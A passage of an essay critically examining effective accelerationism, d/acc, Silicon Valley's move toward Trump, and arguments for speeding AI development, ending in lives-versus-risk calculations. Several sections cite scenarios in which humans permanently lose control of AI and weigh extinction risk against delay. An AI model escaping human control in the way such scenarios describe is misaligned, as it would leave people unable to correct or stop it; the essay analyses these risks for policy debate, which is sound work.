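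Even that example is in doubt. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no replicator can both multiply and decay back into its ingredients at fixed rates per copy. If one did, the heat released in making each new copy would have to grow without limit as the population grew. Real replicators usually decay into other waste products, in which case copying and decay are separate processes and no universal law ties their rates to dissipation. Kolchinsky's objection does not refute the general inequality, which the mathematical physicist David Ruelle (2015) rederived by another method in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, where he judged the physical ideas behind it serious. The mathematics is sound, but it supports much less than e/acc's argument requires.

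### Does nature favour whatever dissipates most?

The e/acc founders rely more directly on a later paper by England and colleagues, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which drops the assumption that anything copies itself. It compares the odds of two possible end states for matter that an outside force keeps pushing, such as a pond of chemicals in sunlight. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique of e/acc's physics on the forum LessWrong, accepts the derivation and explains that four things affect those odds. An end state is likelier if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the system could more easily revert from it, if the system dissipated more energy on average getting there, and if that dissipation varied less from one path to another.

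The first step of e/acc's argument considers only the third of these factors. More dissipation makes an outcome more likely when all else is equal, but all else rarely is, and the other factors can have the opposite effect. For example, dead wood is closer to equilibrium than a living tree.

The critique also points out that life makes little difference to how much energy the Earth dissipates. Sunlight eventually becomes heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare soil. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly as much solar energy in total, yet nothing lives there. To predict which planet will produce life, a scientist has to study each planet's chemistry, and the general principle then adds very little. E/acc also extends the theory to the whole universe, which as far as anyone knows has no outside force driving it and so does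 not meet the theory's conditions.

Some driven systems instead tend to settle into arrangements that dissipate as little as possible, as Helbing and Vicsek found in *Optimal Self-Organization* for driven objects that repel one another. *Acceleration of energy dissipation by biological systems* (2026) defends something closer to the e/acc view, proposing that the processes that dissipate free energy fastest win evolutionary competition. England was more cautious. A reader's comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes his 2015 remark that the idea should seem "too simple an idea to be true", since reality is more complicated than his account of it.

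The second step, that life feeds on free energy, is true and undisputed. The third is an analogy. Markets process information and firms compete for resources, but England's equations describe heat and molecules, and nobody has derived the behaviour of a stock exchange from them. The fourth step depends on the first, so it has the same problems, and it also conflicts with physical limits on growth. *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* (Tushnet, 2026) quotes a calculation by the science writer Adam Becker that if energy use keeps growing at its present rate, in 3,700 years humanity will need the output of every star in the observable universe. That leaves plenty of room for growth this century, but it rules out growth as a permanent law.

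### From "is" to "ought"

Even if all four steps were correct, the fifth would not follow. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that factual premises alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. An argument about what people ought to do also needs at least one premise about what is good. The e/acc founders supply that premise with the phrase "will of the universe", which makes a statistical tendency sound like a wish that people should respect.

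One reader replied under the founders' post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer and explains how useful the nutrients in her body will be to the ecosystem. What he says about the nutrients is true, but it has no bearing on whether he should treat her. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* makes the same point with infant mortality, which was natural for most of history but which people were right to fight.

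The appeal to physics also has the problem that Land had with his brake. People cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If regulators can slow civilisation down, the tendency to accelerate is not a law of that kind, and people need some other reason to go along with it.

Some accelerationists answer that values evolve. Cultures that value growth outlast the others, they argue, so people's values will eventually match what thermodynamics favours. This forecast might be right, but it does not show that the surviving values are good. Slavery, for example, lasted for thousands of years in societies that grew and conquered their neighbours.

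### From growth to human welfare

Many accelerationists don't try to derive values from physics and simply argue that growth is good for people. The economic case for that is much stronger than the thermodynamic one. But the growth that Jezos and bayeslord describe is not obviously growth in human welfare. They begin by writing about turning free energy into *entropy*. When they later discuss the will of the universe, they write that civilisation turns free energy into *utility*, and they never explain the change. Entropy can increase while utility falls. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, the fires dissipated energy faster than most national economies did, and left people worse off.

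The founders also say openly that the beneficiaries need not be human, so by their measure a future with vast machine intelligence and no people could count as a success. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move into something other than living bodies to spread to the stars. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist.

One of Verdon's defenders, commenting on LessWrong's *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, calls it a smear to say that he would accept an AI that kills everyone, since he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. But his valuing consciousness doesn't show that it would survive. On that, the founders say only that unconscious machines would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" to conscious ones, and they give no evidence. Chess programs have beaten every human player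 for years, and hardly anyone thinks they needed to be conscious to do it.

### The argument that does not need physics

The same commenter suggests a better reading of the movement, in which its real disagreement with AI safety advocates is over whether markets tend to keep technology in line with what people want. About half of the founders' *Notes* is on this subject, and most of that half doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

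They argue that central control of a complex society fails for several reasons. The people in charge see only part of what is happening, and reports lose accuracy as they move up a hierarchy. Regulators have to rely on models simple enough for a person to understand, which predict the first effects of a rule but miss the later ones. If the people at the top are corrupt, the whole system goes wrong. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against economic planning in the 1940s, and the record of planned economies tends to support it.

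The founders also use a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. If two companies of equal size both stay the same size every year, their average growth rate stays at zero. If one instead grows by 10 percent a year and the other shrinks by 10 percent, the average starts at zero but rises as the growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Rules that make everyone do the same thing remove the differences that selection works on. So when a new technology appears, Jezos and bayeslord would let many people try many uses for it and see what lasts.

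This is a good argument for a presumption against central control, and it has some force in AI policy because forecasts about AI have often been wrong. But it has two weaknesses. First, Fisher's "fitness" means success at reproducing, and the market equivalent is profit, so selection will also favour a product that makes money by harming people who have no say in the sale. Second, trial and error only works if someone survives to learn from the errors. An investor can lose nine bets out of ten and come out ahead, provided that no single bet can bankrupt him. The main dispute is whether advanced AI could cause a loss we can't recover from, and a general argument for experimentation can't settle that.

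The argument also doesn't favour speed as such. A society that adapts well might slow down in some area after finding that it had moved too fast. And if variety is valuable, it should be valuable in government too. The founders seem to agree, because they are enthusiastic about an "archipelago" of small states with competing rules. By that reasoning, it is worth letting each of the fifty American states try its own AI laws, but most techno-optimists in Washington have not drawn that conclusion.

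### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of this distrust of central power but thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. He calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential.

Buterin's case for d/acc starts from the balance between attack and defence. If defending is easier than attacking, small communities can protect themselves without giving anyone too much power. Otherwise, frightened people look for a strong protector, who may become the next threat. Buterin therefore wants to speed up technologies that favour defence, such as better ventilation and faster vaccines against pandemics, or software that is much harder to break into. Society would still advance quickly, but it would develop defences before weapons. D/acc can also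 appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because clean indoor air is useful even if nobody ever uses AI to design a virus.

d/acc has difficulties too. Many technologies serve both attack and defence, and a system that finds software flaws so that its owners can repair them can find them for attackers as well. Someone also has to decide which technologies count as defensive and pay for them, which brings back some of the steering that e/acc says cannot work. And if advanced AI heavily favours attackers and arrives before the defences do, d/acc may not be enough without slowing AI.

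Buterin and Verdon debated each other in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast episode from March. The episode summed up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully "or risk losing control". The two men discussed open-source software, open hardware, AI that runs on people's own machines, and whether anyone should slow AI down. Two months later, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), Buterin promoted "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

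D/acc is more defensible than e/acc. It keeps the best part of e/acc, the argument for decentralisation, and does not depend on the claim that the universe has a will.

### Is e/acc right-wing?

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) say the movement is not right-wing. Verdon has described the contest between left and right as the "previous culture war", now replaced by one between acceleration and degrowth. In early 2024, The New Atlantis reported an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. The poll is now old and covered only people who chose to answer it, but it suggests that the early movement was not simply a branch of the Republican Party.

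Effective accelerationism's ideas are mostly libertarian. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomes its "radically libertarian slant". Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* also traces accelerationism to Silicon Valley's libertarian ethos, although the text it studies is Andreessen's manifesto. On the two axes that Hanania and Lyons use, e/acc is firmly at the "welcome change" end of one but harder to place on the other, hierarchy. Its founders attack top-down control, but they are untroubled by whatever inequality competition produces and would let more intelligent beings supersede less intelligent ones.

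Critics place e/acc further to the right. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) objects that e/acc puts a technological imperative above human dignity and presents the result as inevitable. That is a fair description of the "will of the universe" passages, but it fits the pages on decentralisation poorly. The columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), made the more practical complaint that what he calls reactionary futurism would turn people against the politics of growth by showing contempt for so much of society. The musician Grimes had given Verdon and bayeslord a similar warning in person, telling them that they were "freaking people out" and provoking calls for regulation.

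The case for calling e/acc right-wing rests more on its allies than on its doctrine. Andreessen embraced it before he backed Donald Trump. The investor Joe Lonsdale, a Republican donor, had Verdon on his podcast and praised e/acc as an antidote to the "degrowth and doomer movements". A left-wing accelerationist could accept most of the *Notes* apart from the passages on capitalism, but few have. The people with money and political access who adopted the label mostly ended up on the right.

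Verdon still runs Extropic, so he has a commercial as well as a philosophical interest in demand for AI hardware. He also still makes the argument from physics. About twenty minutes of his 2026 debate with Buterin on a16z crypto's programme covered thermodynamics and entropy. He also gave an interview for a documentary film, and the physicist Steve Hsu released that interview as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Its segment on e/acc's physics framework runs for nearly 23 minutes, longer than the one headed "Accelerate or Die".

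## Why did part of Silicon Valley move to the right?

Marc Andreessen supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, as most technology executives did. In July 2024 he was on a list of 17 investors and founders who backed Donald Trump, which David Sacks had posted on X with the words "Come on in, the water's warm" (Fortune, 2024).

### How many people moved

The shift involved a lot of money from a small number of people. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, most of it to elect Trump. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. Musk's spending was more than fifty times that amount, so it makes up most of any total for technology money on Trump's side.

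Andreessen's firm, a16z, spent far more on cryptocurrency politics than he spent on supporting Trump. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, puts the firm's political spending at nearly $50 million by July 2024. Most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main political committee. Fairshake opposed two Democrats in their primaries, spending $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, but it also supported Democrats who were friendly to crypto.

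Tech employees barely moved to the right. They were already donating mostly to Democrats, and in 2024 the staff of Google and Microsoft were again among the larger sources of money for the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. Donation records are an imperfect guide, because campaigns only have to name donors who give more than $200, and a Trump supporter at a liberal company may prefer not to be named. Still, the main question is why a few dozen very rich people changed sides when most of their employees did not.

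### Founders against bureaucracy

Hanania starts with the kind of person who founds a company. He thinks paperwork attracts conformists, and he ranks institutions by how much of it they produce, from universities, which produce the most, to a new company run by a few friends. He gives the example of a professor who has to wait for an ethics board to approve a survey that a newspaper could run without asking anyone. He sees founders as people who could not stand to work with that much paperwork.

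Hanania writes that around 2010, successful founders mostly stayed out of politics, and the public associated them with the left. He thinks four things changed this. Journalists and academics became preoccupied with race and sexuality, and the press turned against the technology industry. Founders who lived in San Francisco saw homelessness and disorder grow and blamed misguided compassion. The fourth was Covid. People in Silicon Valley had worried about the virus early, when some liberals were calling such worries racist, but California kept its restrictions long after vaccines had arrived. Musk moved Tesla to Texas over the restrictions.

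This account fits the donation pattern well, since it predicts that founders would move and employees would not. It also explains why Musk and Andreessen so often argue about culture in public, which rich conservatives from the oil business rarely do. But it is a flattering theory, in which people moved right because they were cleverer and braver than their neighbours, and it does not easily explain why many founders who lived in the same city under the same rules kept voting for Democrats.

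### Andreessen's "Deal"

Andreessen's own explanation is also partly cultural. In a January 2025 interview with the Hoover Institution, he described an unwritten bargain he calls "the Deal". Under it, a founder could build a company, get rich, give the money away and be admired for all of it, including by presidents. In 1996 Andreessen appeared with Bill Clinton in what he says was the first presidential webcast, and a thrilled Clinton phoned him afterwards.

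He dates the end of the Deal to 2013, when a new generation of employees began to demand political action from their companies. He thinks the Iraq War, the financial crisis and Occupy Wall Street had radicalised them as students. As a Facebook director and an early investor in Twitter, he sat in on some of the first discussions of how to define hate speech and misinformation, and he regards those discussions as the start of a slide into political censorship. He still preferred Clinton to Trump in 2016, but by 2018 or 2019 he was having doubts, and he calls the years after 2020 "completely insane".

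In *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*, a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat from the same month, Andreessen said that the young employees had become "some version of radical Marxist". The label fits poorly, since they mostly wanted universal healthcare and stricter antitrust law. Gurri (2025), in *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor*, argues that the oligarchs, not the young radicals, turned against the system that made them. Some of the evidence comes from Andreessen himself, who told the Hoover Institution that Al Gore's legislation had paid for the network and the supercomputing centre he used as a student in Illinois, and that his later work depended on both.

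### The Little Tech Agenda

The investors also attribute the shift to government policy. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and his a16z co-founder Ben Horowitz (2024) said that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They accused federal agencies of using investigations and threats to cripple the blockchain industry and of preparing to do the same to AI. They also said that regulators were pressing banks to drop founders they disliked and stopping large companies from buying start-ups.

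Merger policy matters a great deal to venture capital firms. They buy hard-to-trade shares in young companies and usually get their money back only when a company goes public or a larger one buys it. If regulators block those purchases, a firm may be unable to sell its shares. This complaint fits poorly in a document that defends small companies against big ones, and Andreessen himself has spent years on the board of Meta, one of the biggest.

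Their last grievance was a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of something the owner has not sold. Suppose investors value a founder's stake at $200 million. The founder may have little cash, and the company may be worthless in two years, but the tax could be due now. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that it would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. That was an exaggeration, because Biden's proposal covered only people worth more than $100 million and offered easier terms to those whose wealth was mostly in private companies. Congress never passed it.

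In the document, Horowitz and Andreessen promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party. Eleven days later they endorsed Trump in a podcast episode, *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), and gave taxes, AI and crypto as their main reasons. They had recently spent three hours at dinner with him. In his platform, Trump promised to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he called dangerous. The order was milder than that description suggests. It required developers of the very largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but it did not ban anything or require a licence to build a model.

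The *Little Tech Agenda* also called for more high-skilled immigration, which much of Trump's party opposes, so he was not an obvious match on every point.

### What did officials say in May 2024?

The most serious charge concerns private meetings in Washington that spring. Andreessen and Horowitz have described them several times, and the descriptions differ.

In the July 2024 podcast, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, Horowitz said the officials they had met included Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. He complained that the White House thought it knew that start-ups would not matter and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". Many people in the industry would have agreed with that forecast in 2024, because training a frontier model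 was so expensive.

By November, Andreessen was describing a ban. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said not to bother starting AI companies, because "There's no way that we're going to permit that to happen", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*. When Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered that you endorse Donald Trump.

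The *Times* interview has the fullest version, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces. In it, senior White House staff tell the two men that AI will be left to two or three large companies under direct government control, and that "There will be no start-ups." Andreessen asks how anyone could ban open-source AI when it is only mathematics and code on the internet. He says they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

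None of the officials he met has publicly backed up this account. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) pointed out that nobody knows how the others in the room would remember it. TechCrunch later reported that Sam Altman said he had been in meetings with the administration and never heard such a plan. His denial is some evidence against the account, but limited, because he was not in Andreessen's meetings and had a reason to deny the scheme, which would have favoured OpenAI. In its summary of a January meeting, the White House (2024) committed the administration to promoting competition and applying antitrust law to new industries. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later described the administration's work as laying a foundation for whoever governed next.

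Andreessen was expecting to hear something like this. Ten months before the meetings, he was already warning on a podcast that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", as Fortune (2023) reported. Because he believed that, he may have heard a prediction that few companies would survive as a promise to make that happen. The officials probably did say that a handful of closely supervised companies would dominate AI. The claim that they planned to forbid all others rests on the memory of two investors. Nothing the administration published went nearly that far, although public statements cannot prove what officials said in private.

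### Business interest and access

Critics attribute the move to money. a16z had invested in AI companies including Mistral, Character.AI and Musk's xAI, and it called itself one of the largest crypto investors in the world. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who campaigned against a Californian AI safety bill, told Fortune (2024) in December, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

Financial self-interest explains the timing fairly well, because the Biden administration threatened these people's returns. It explains less well who moved, since Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla are investors with much the same exposure to tax and merger policy, and both supported Harris.

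The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a subtler argument, that the business shaped how these people think as well as what they want. He finished his essay on the Silicon Valley right before a16z's founders endorsed Trump, so he did not devise the argument to explain the endorsement. In the passage quoted in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, he writes that the Valley's thinking has become "drunk on its own business model", with wild premises leading to wilder claims. This is plausible, because someone who has grown rich from a few huge successes among many failed bets will tend to see a rule that prevents harm mainly as one that might have prevented the next Google. The magazine Liberties adds that venture capital rewards people for trusting their own judgement over everyone else's, a habit that serves them less well in politics. It calls the resulting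 ideology self-serving but "not entirely in bad faith", which seems right.

Techdirt argues that even policy was a pretext and the investors wanted access. In the July 2024 podcast, Andreessen and Horowitz complained at length that Biden would not see them and that Gary Gensler, who led the agency suing crypto companies, had ignored at least six requests for a meeting. When the investor Jason Calacanis was asked in 2026 why his peers had resented Biden so much, he replied, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He said he was explaining their view, not his own. By his account, business people would rather pay tribute to a president who listens than be ignored by one who leaves them alone.

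By June 2026 the Trump administration had restricted the release of frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which was closer to what Andreessen said he feared than anything Biden had done. Techdirt found no public regret from him or Horowitz. Their silence fits the access theory, and so does their firm's role in the administration. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials on AI. But a firm with that much influence might also keep quiet in public because it is arguing in private. At least one Trump ally did object openly. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks warned the restrictions risked undercutting Trump's own strategy.

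### Thiel and the techno-populists

These explanations all assume that the investors tolerated the alliance with Trump to get something else. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, accepts this for Andreessen and Horowitz but disagrees with Jasmine Sun and other writers who apply it to everyone. He argues that populism itself attracted some technologists. His main example is Peter Thiel, who sees universities, the Democratic Party and the big technology companies as defenders of a stagnant status quo. In January 2020, a year before Biden took office, Thiel wrote in an email about a "broken generational compact", under which the old had done well and the young were shut out.

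Thiel had also backed Trump in 2016, when hardly anyone else in the industry would, so nothing Biden did as president can explain his support. It is harder to tell how many others think as he does. McGillis calls techno-populism an undercurrent, and Thiel's visibility can make it look bigger than it is. If McGillis is right, though, techno-populists did not join Trump's movement to get better regulation, so a bad regulation will not make them leave.

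### Why the dates and the interviews do not settle it

Covid rules, disorder in San Francisco, the crypto lawsuits, the merger cases, the AI order and the boom that followed ChatGPT all happened between 2020 and 2024, so the timing alone can't show which was the decisive cause.

The meetings of May 2024 explain at most why a16z chose Trump. Horowitz had already announced in December 2023 that the firm would fund "techno-optimist" candidates, so the meetings did not bring it into politics. Musk, Sacks and Joe Lonsdale were supporting Ron DeSantis by 2023, so the meetings did not turn them into Republicans either.

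The investors' own accounts are useful, but they may have picked a side first and found reasons later. Hanania saw this in a friend who worked in biotechnology. When Hanania told him that religious conservatives were the people most likely to shut his field down, the friend would not accept it and kept imagining ways in which liberals might do so instead. Andreessen may be doing something similar when he traces his break with the Democrats to employees in 2013, since he supported the party's presidential candidate three years later. Interviewers also mostly question the people who switched. Comparing investors who held a lot of crypto with similar investors who held none would be more informative than another podcast interview.

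The reasons probably differ from person to person. Policy best explains why Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump when they did. Culture and Covid better explain Musk's move, and Thiel was already on the right.

### After 2025

Sun, quoted by McGillis, said after the first year of Trump's second term that she had seen "a sense of embarrassment and a sense of retreat" among investors like Andreessen. Donations showed no such retreat, and Shephard (2026), in *There's One Group That Still Loves Trump*, wrote in September that billionaires loved the president more than ever and were spending heavily to prove it. Five weeks before the November midterm elections, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went to the White House to sign on to Trump's "Super Intelligence" agenda, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026).

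Within a week of the Democrats' victory, some technology leaders were planning "a dramatic shift in strategy", according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Schütt (2026), in *Erst MAGA, jetzt moderat*, described Musk and Altman approaching Democrats, and Conzett (2026), in *Musk, Zuckerberg, Karp*, also named Zuckerberg and Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, among those moving away from Trump. People who change direction within weeks of an election are probably following power. But this is weak evidence about the committed members of the Tech Right, because Altman and Zuckerberg never belonged to it and had mainly been keeping on good terms with whoever was in government.

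Those who moved right may not find it easy to return to the Democrats. In September, CalMatters' *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (2026) urged the party to stop treating the people who build new technology as political enemies. Two months later, Newsroom America reported, Democrats attacked AI, data centres, Big Tech and Musk by name in their victory speeches.

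## Would faster AI save lives and make everyone richer?

Andreessen published his reasons for wanting AI quickly a year before he endorsed Trump. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published in June, he went through five common fears about AI and rejected all but one, that bad people will use it to do bad things. He then added a fear of his own, that China will win the race. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) followed in October and extended the argument to energy, markets and life on other planets. His firm, a16z, still promotes the manifesto, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

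### The argument step by step

Andreessen did not write either essay as a formal argument, but together they contain one:

1. Growth is the source of nearly everything good. Societies that stop growing turn to fighting over what they already have.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources have limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely.
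3. Intelligence produces technology. Smarter people do better in almost every area of life, and AI will add to everyone's intelligence.
4. AI will therefore speed up growth and prevent many deaths, from causes as different as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.
5. AI will not kill us all, because it is mathematics and code with no goals of its own.
6. Slowing AI down therefore costs lives, and Andreessen calls the deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

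The first step is mostly right about poor countries, where growth has paid for food, clean water and medicine, and the second is close to textbook economics. But Andreessen exaggerates past gains when he writes that human intelligence has raised the standard of living about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. The Stanford economist Charles Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, where people live not much better than most humans in history did. A 50-fold gain is still very large, and it is enough to support the argument.

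On the third step, the critic Alan Jacobs objects in his annotations to the June essay that Andreessen lists what intelligence has achieved but leaves out weapons. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad outcomes, but he never weighs them against the benefits.

The argument depends most on the fifth step, because without it the benefits in the first four must be weighed against a possible catastrophe. Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a "category error" and says AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor in the same essay. A system can also do great harm without being alive, as a badly designed autopilot can.

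If the fifth step is wrong, the sixth can also be used to argue against building AI quickly, because rushing out an AI that kills people causes preventable deaths too. The word "murder" is wrong in any case, since it treats failing to rescue someone as killing them. By that standard, an investor commits murder by backing a crypto exchange when he could have backed a malaria vaccine.

### Has progress outside computing stalled?

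Peter Thiel has a different reason for urgency. Since about 2008, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014), he has argued that advances in computing have hidden disappointing progress in energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel. In his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*, excerpted in Pollack's *Whither Hence?* (2011), Thiel writes that real wages have been broadly stagnant since oil prices quadrupled in 1973, and that progress in computers and failure in energy have roughly cancelled each other out. He told UnHerd in 2022 that there had been "limited progress in the world of atoms", and he blamed the Club of Rome, a group that campaigned against the belief in infinite growth. He still broadly held this view in 2025, though he says he only ever meant that progress had slowed, not stopped.

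Productivity statistics support him. The economist Robert Gordon estimated how much American output grew for reasons other than more work and more machinery, the usual rough measure of technological progress. He found that this growth averaged about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, and well under 1 percent a year for most of the next four decades. Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970. Even in computing, by one well-known estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

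Thiel's argument from wages is weaker. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes him arguing that progress should bring prosperity, so flat incomes suggest little progress. He allows that "other factors" can offset the gains from technology, and several have. Top earners and shareholders took a growing share of American income, employers spent more on health insurance and less on pay rises, and price indexes are bad at measuring improvements in products.

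There has also been progress outside computing. The age-adjusted American death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970, and solar panels cost less than a hundredth of what they did in the mid-1970s. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues that small advances like these often add up to large changes, and that society lacks good institutions and incentives rather than ideas. *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* adds that people already worried about technological stagnation in the 1960s. Americans weren't especially keen on the future then either, and the month of the moon landing was the only one in which a majority thought the Apollo programme was worth its cost.

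There was a slowdown, but "stagnation" overstates it. For AI, the cause of the slowdown matters more than its exact size. If new ideas have become harder to find, machines that do research are the obvious remedy. But if Thiel is right to blame a political culture that turned against growth, smarter machines may mostly produce designs that nobody is allowed to build.

### Mathematics and medicine

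AI's results so far suggest that both explanations are partly true. Gains have been fast in mathematics, which needs little besides ideas. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems have since solved open research problems. Andreessen's claim that AI multiplies intelligence looks much stronger now than in 2023.

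Medicine is moving more slowly. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published promising results from a trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that its researchers found with AI. But the trial had only 71 patients, and regulators usually want much larger ones before they approve a drug. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that even after a discovery, a treatment has to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Many deaths could also be prevented without new discoveries. Nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat.

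Delaying AI can still harm patients even if trials are slow. If finding the drug is what takes the time, a discovery that comes a year later reaches patients a year later. The delay does less harm if trials are the bottleneck, because extra candidates would only have joined a queue. The harm also depends on what is delayed. A pause on the largest general-purpose models could exempt specialised drug-design software, but Andreessen objects to "any deceleration of AI" and makes no such distinction.

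### What does a year's delay cost?

A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. The numbers are illustrative and not a forecast.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. But a delay might also give researchers time to make AI safer and so lower the chance that it causes human extinction. Six million is 0.075 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, a year's delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 4.925 percent.

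The table varies both assumptions. It gives the expected number of lives that a one-year delay saves, or costs where the number is negative.

| Share of yearly deaths AI would prevent | Delay lowers extinction risk by 0.001 points | Lowers it by 0.1 points | Lowers it by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −0.5 million | +7.4 million | +79 million |
| 10 percent | −5.9 million | +2 million | +74 million |
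| 100 percent | −60 million | −52 million | +20 million |

Whether a delay saves lives overall depends on how much it changes the risk of extinction. Even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to at most 60 million deaths, the same as the expected toll from 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. A delay that lowers the risk by more than that is worthwhile however good AI turns out to be at medicine, while one that barely lowers it is a bad idea even if AI's medical benefits are modest. A delay could also raise the risk, for instance by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Counting future generations would make the case for caution much stronger, because extinction would also prevent their lives.

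Andreessen in effect puts the reduction in risk at zero, because he thinks there is no such risk. Other estimates are much higher. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control. If an AI company instead put its computing power into safety research first and then caught up, reaching no milestone more than 12 months late, that chance would fall to 8 percent. The company's customers would lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years.

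A fall of 67 points is about 90 times the largest fall that could be needed to justify a year's delay. But Gan's result depends on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, researchers using all of a company's computing power need 2.9 months to halve the risk. If they take much longer, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within Gan's limits.

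Bostrom's view is closer to the accelerationists'. He compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because 170,000 people already die every day. His simplest model counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If AI added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below 33 percent.

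That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, the best delay depends on how dangerous AI is at the start and how fast it becomes safer, and is usually a few years at most. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it widely, because safety researchers learn fastest once they can study the real system. Bostrom often finds that a pause is best even when AI could give people centuries of extra life, though Andreessen's rule about murder would forbid it.

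The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism and calls the position abhorrent. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would cite it as loose support for going faster and ignore its assumptions. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, though he thinks doing so may be one part of a sensible view.

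### How much risk is wealth worth?

The table counts lives and leaves out money, although Andreessen promises both. Charles Jones studied how much danger people should accept in return for growth, first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula from economics:

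u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

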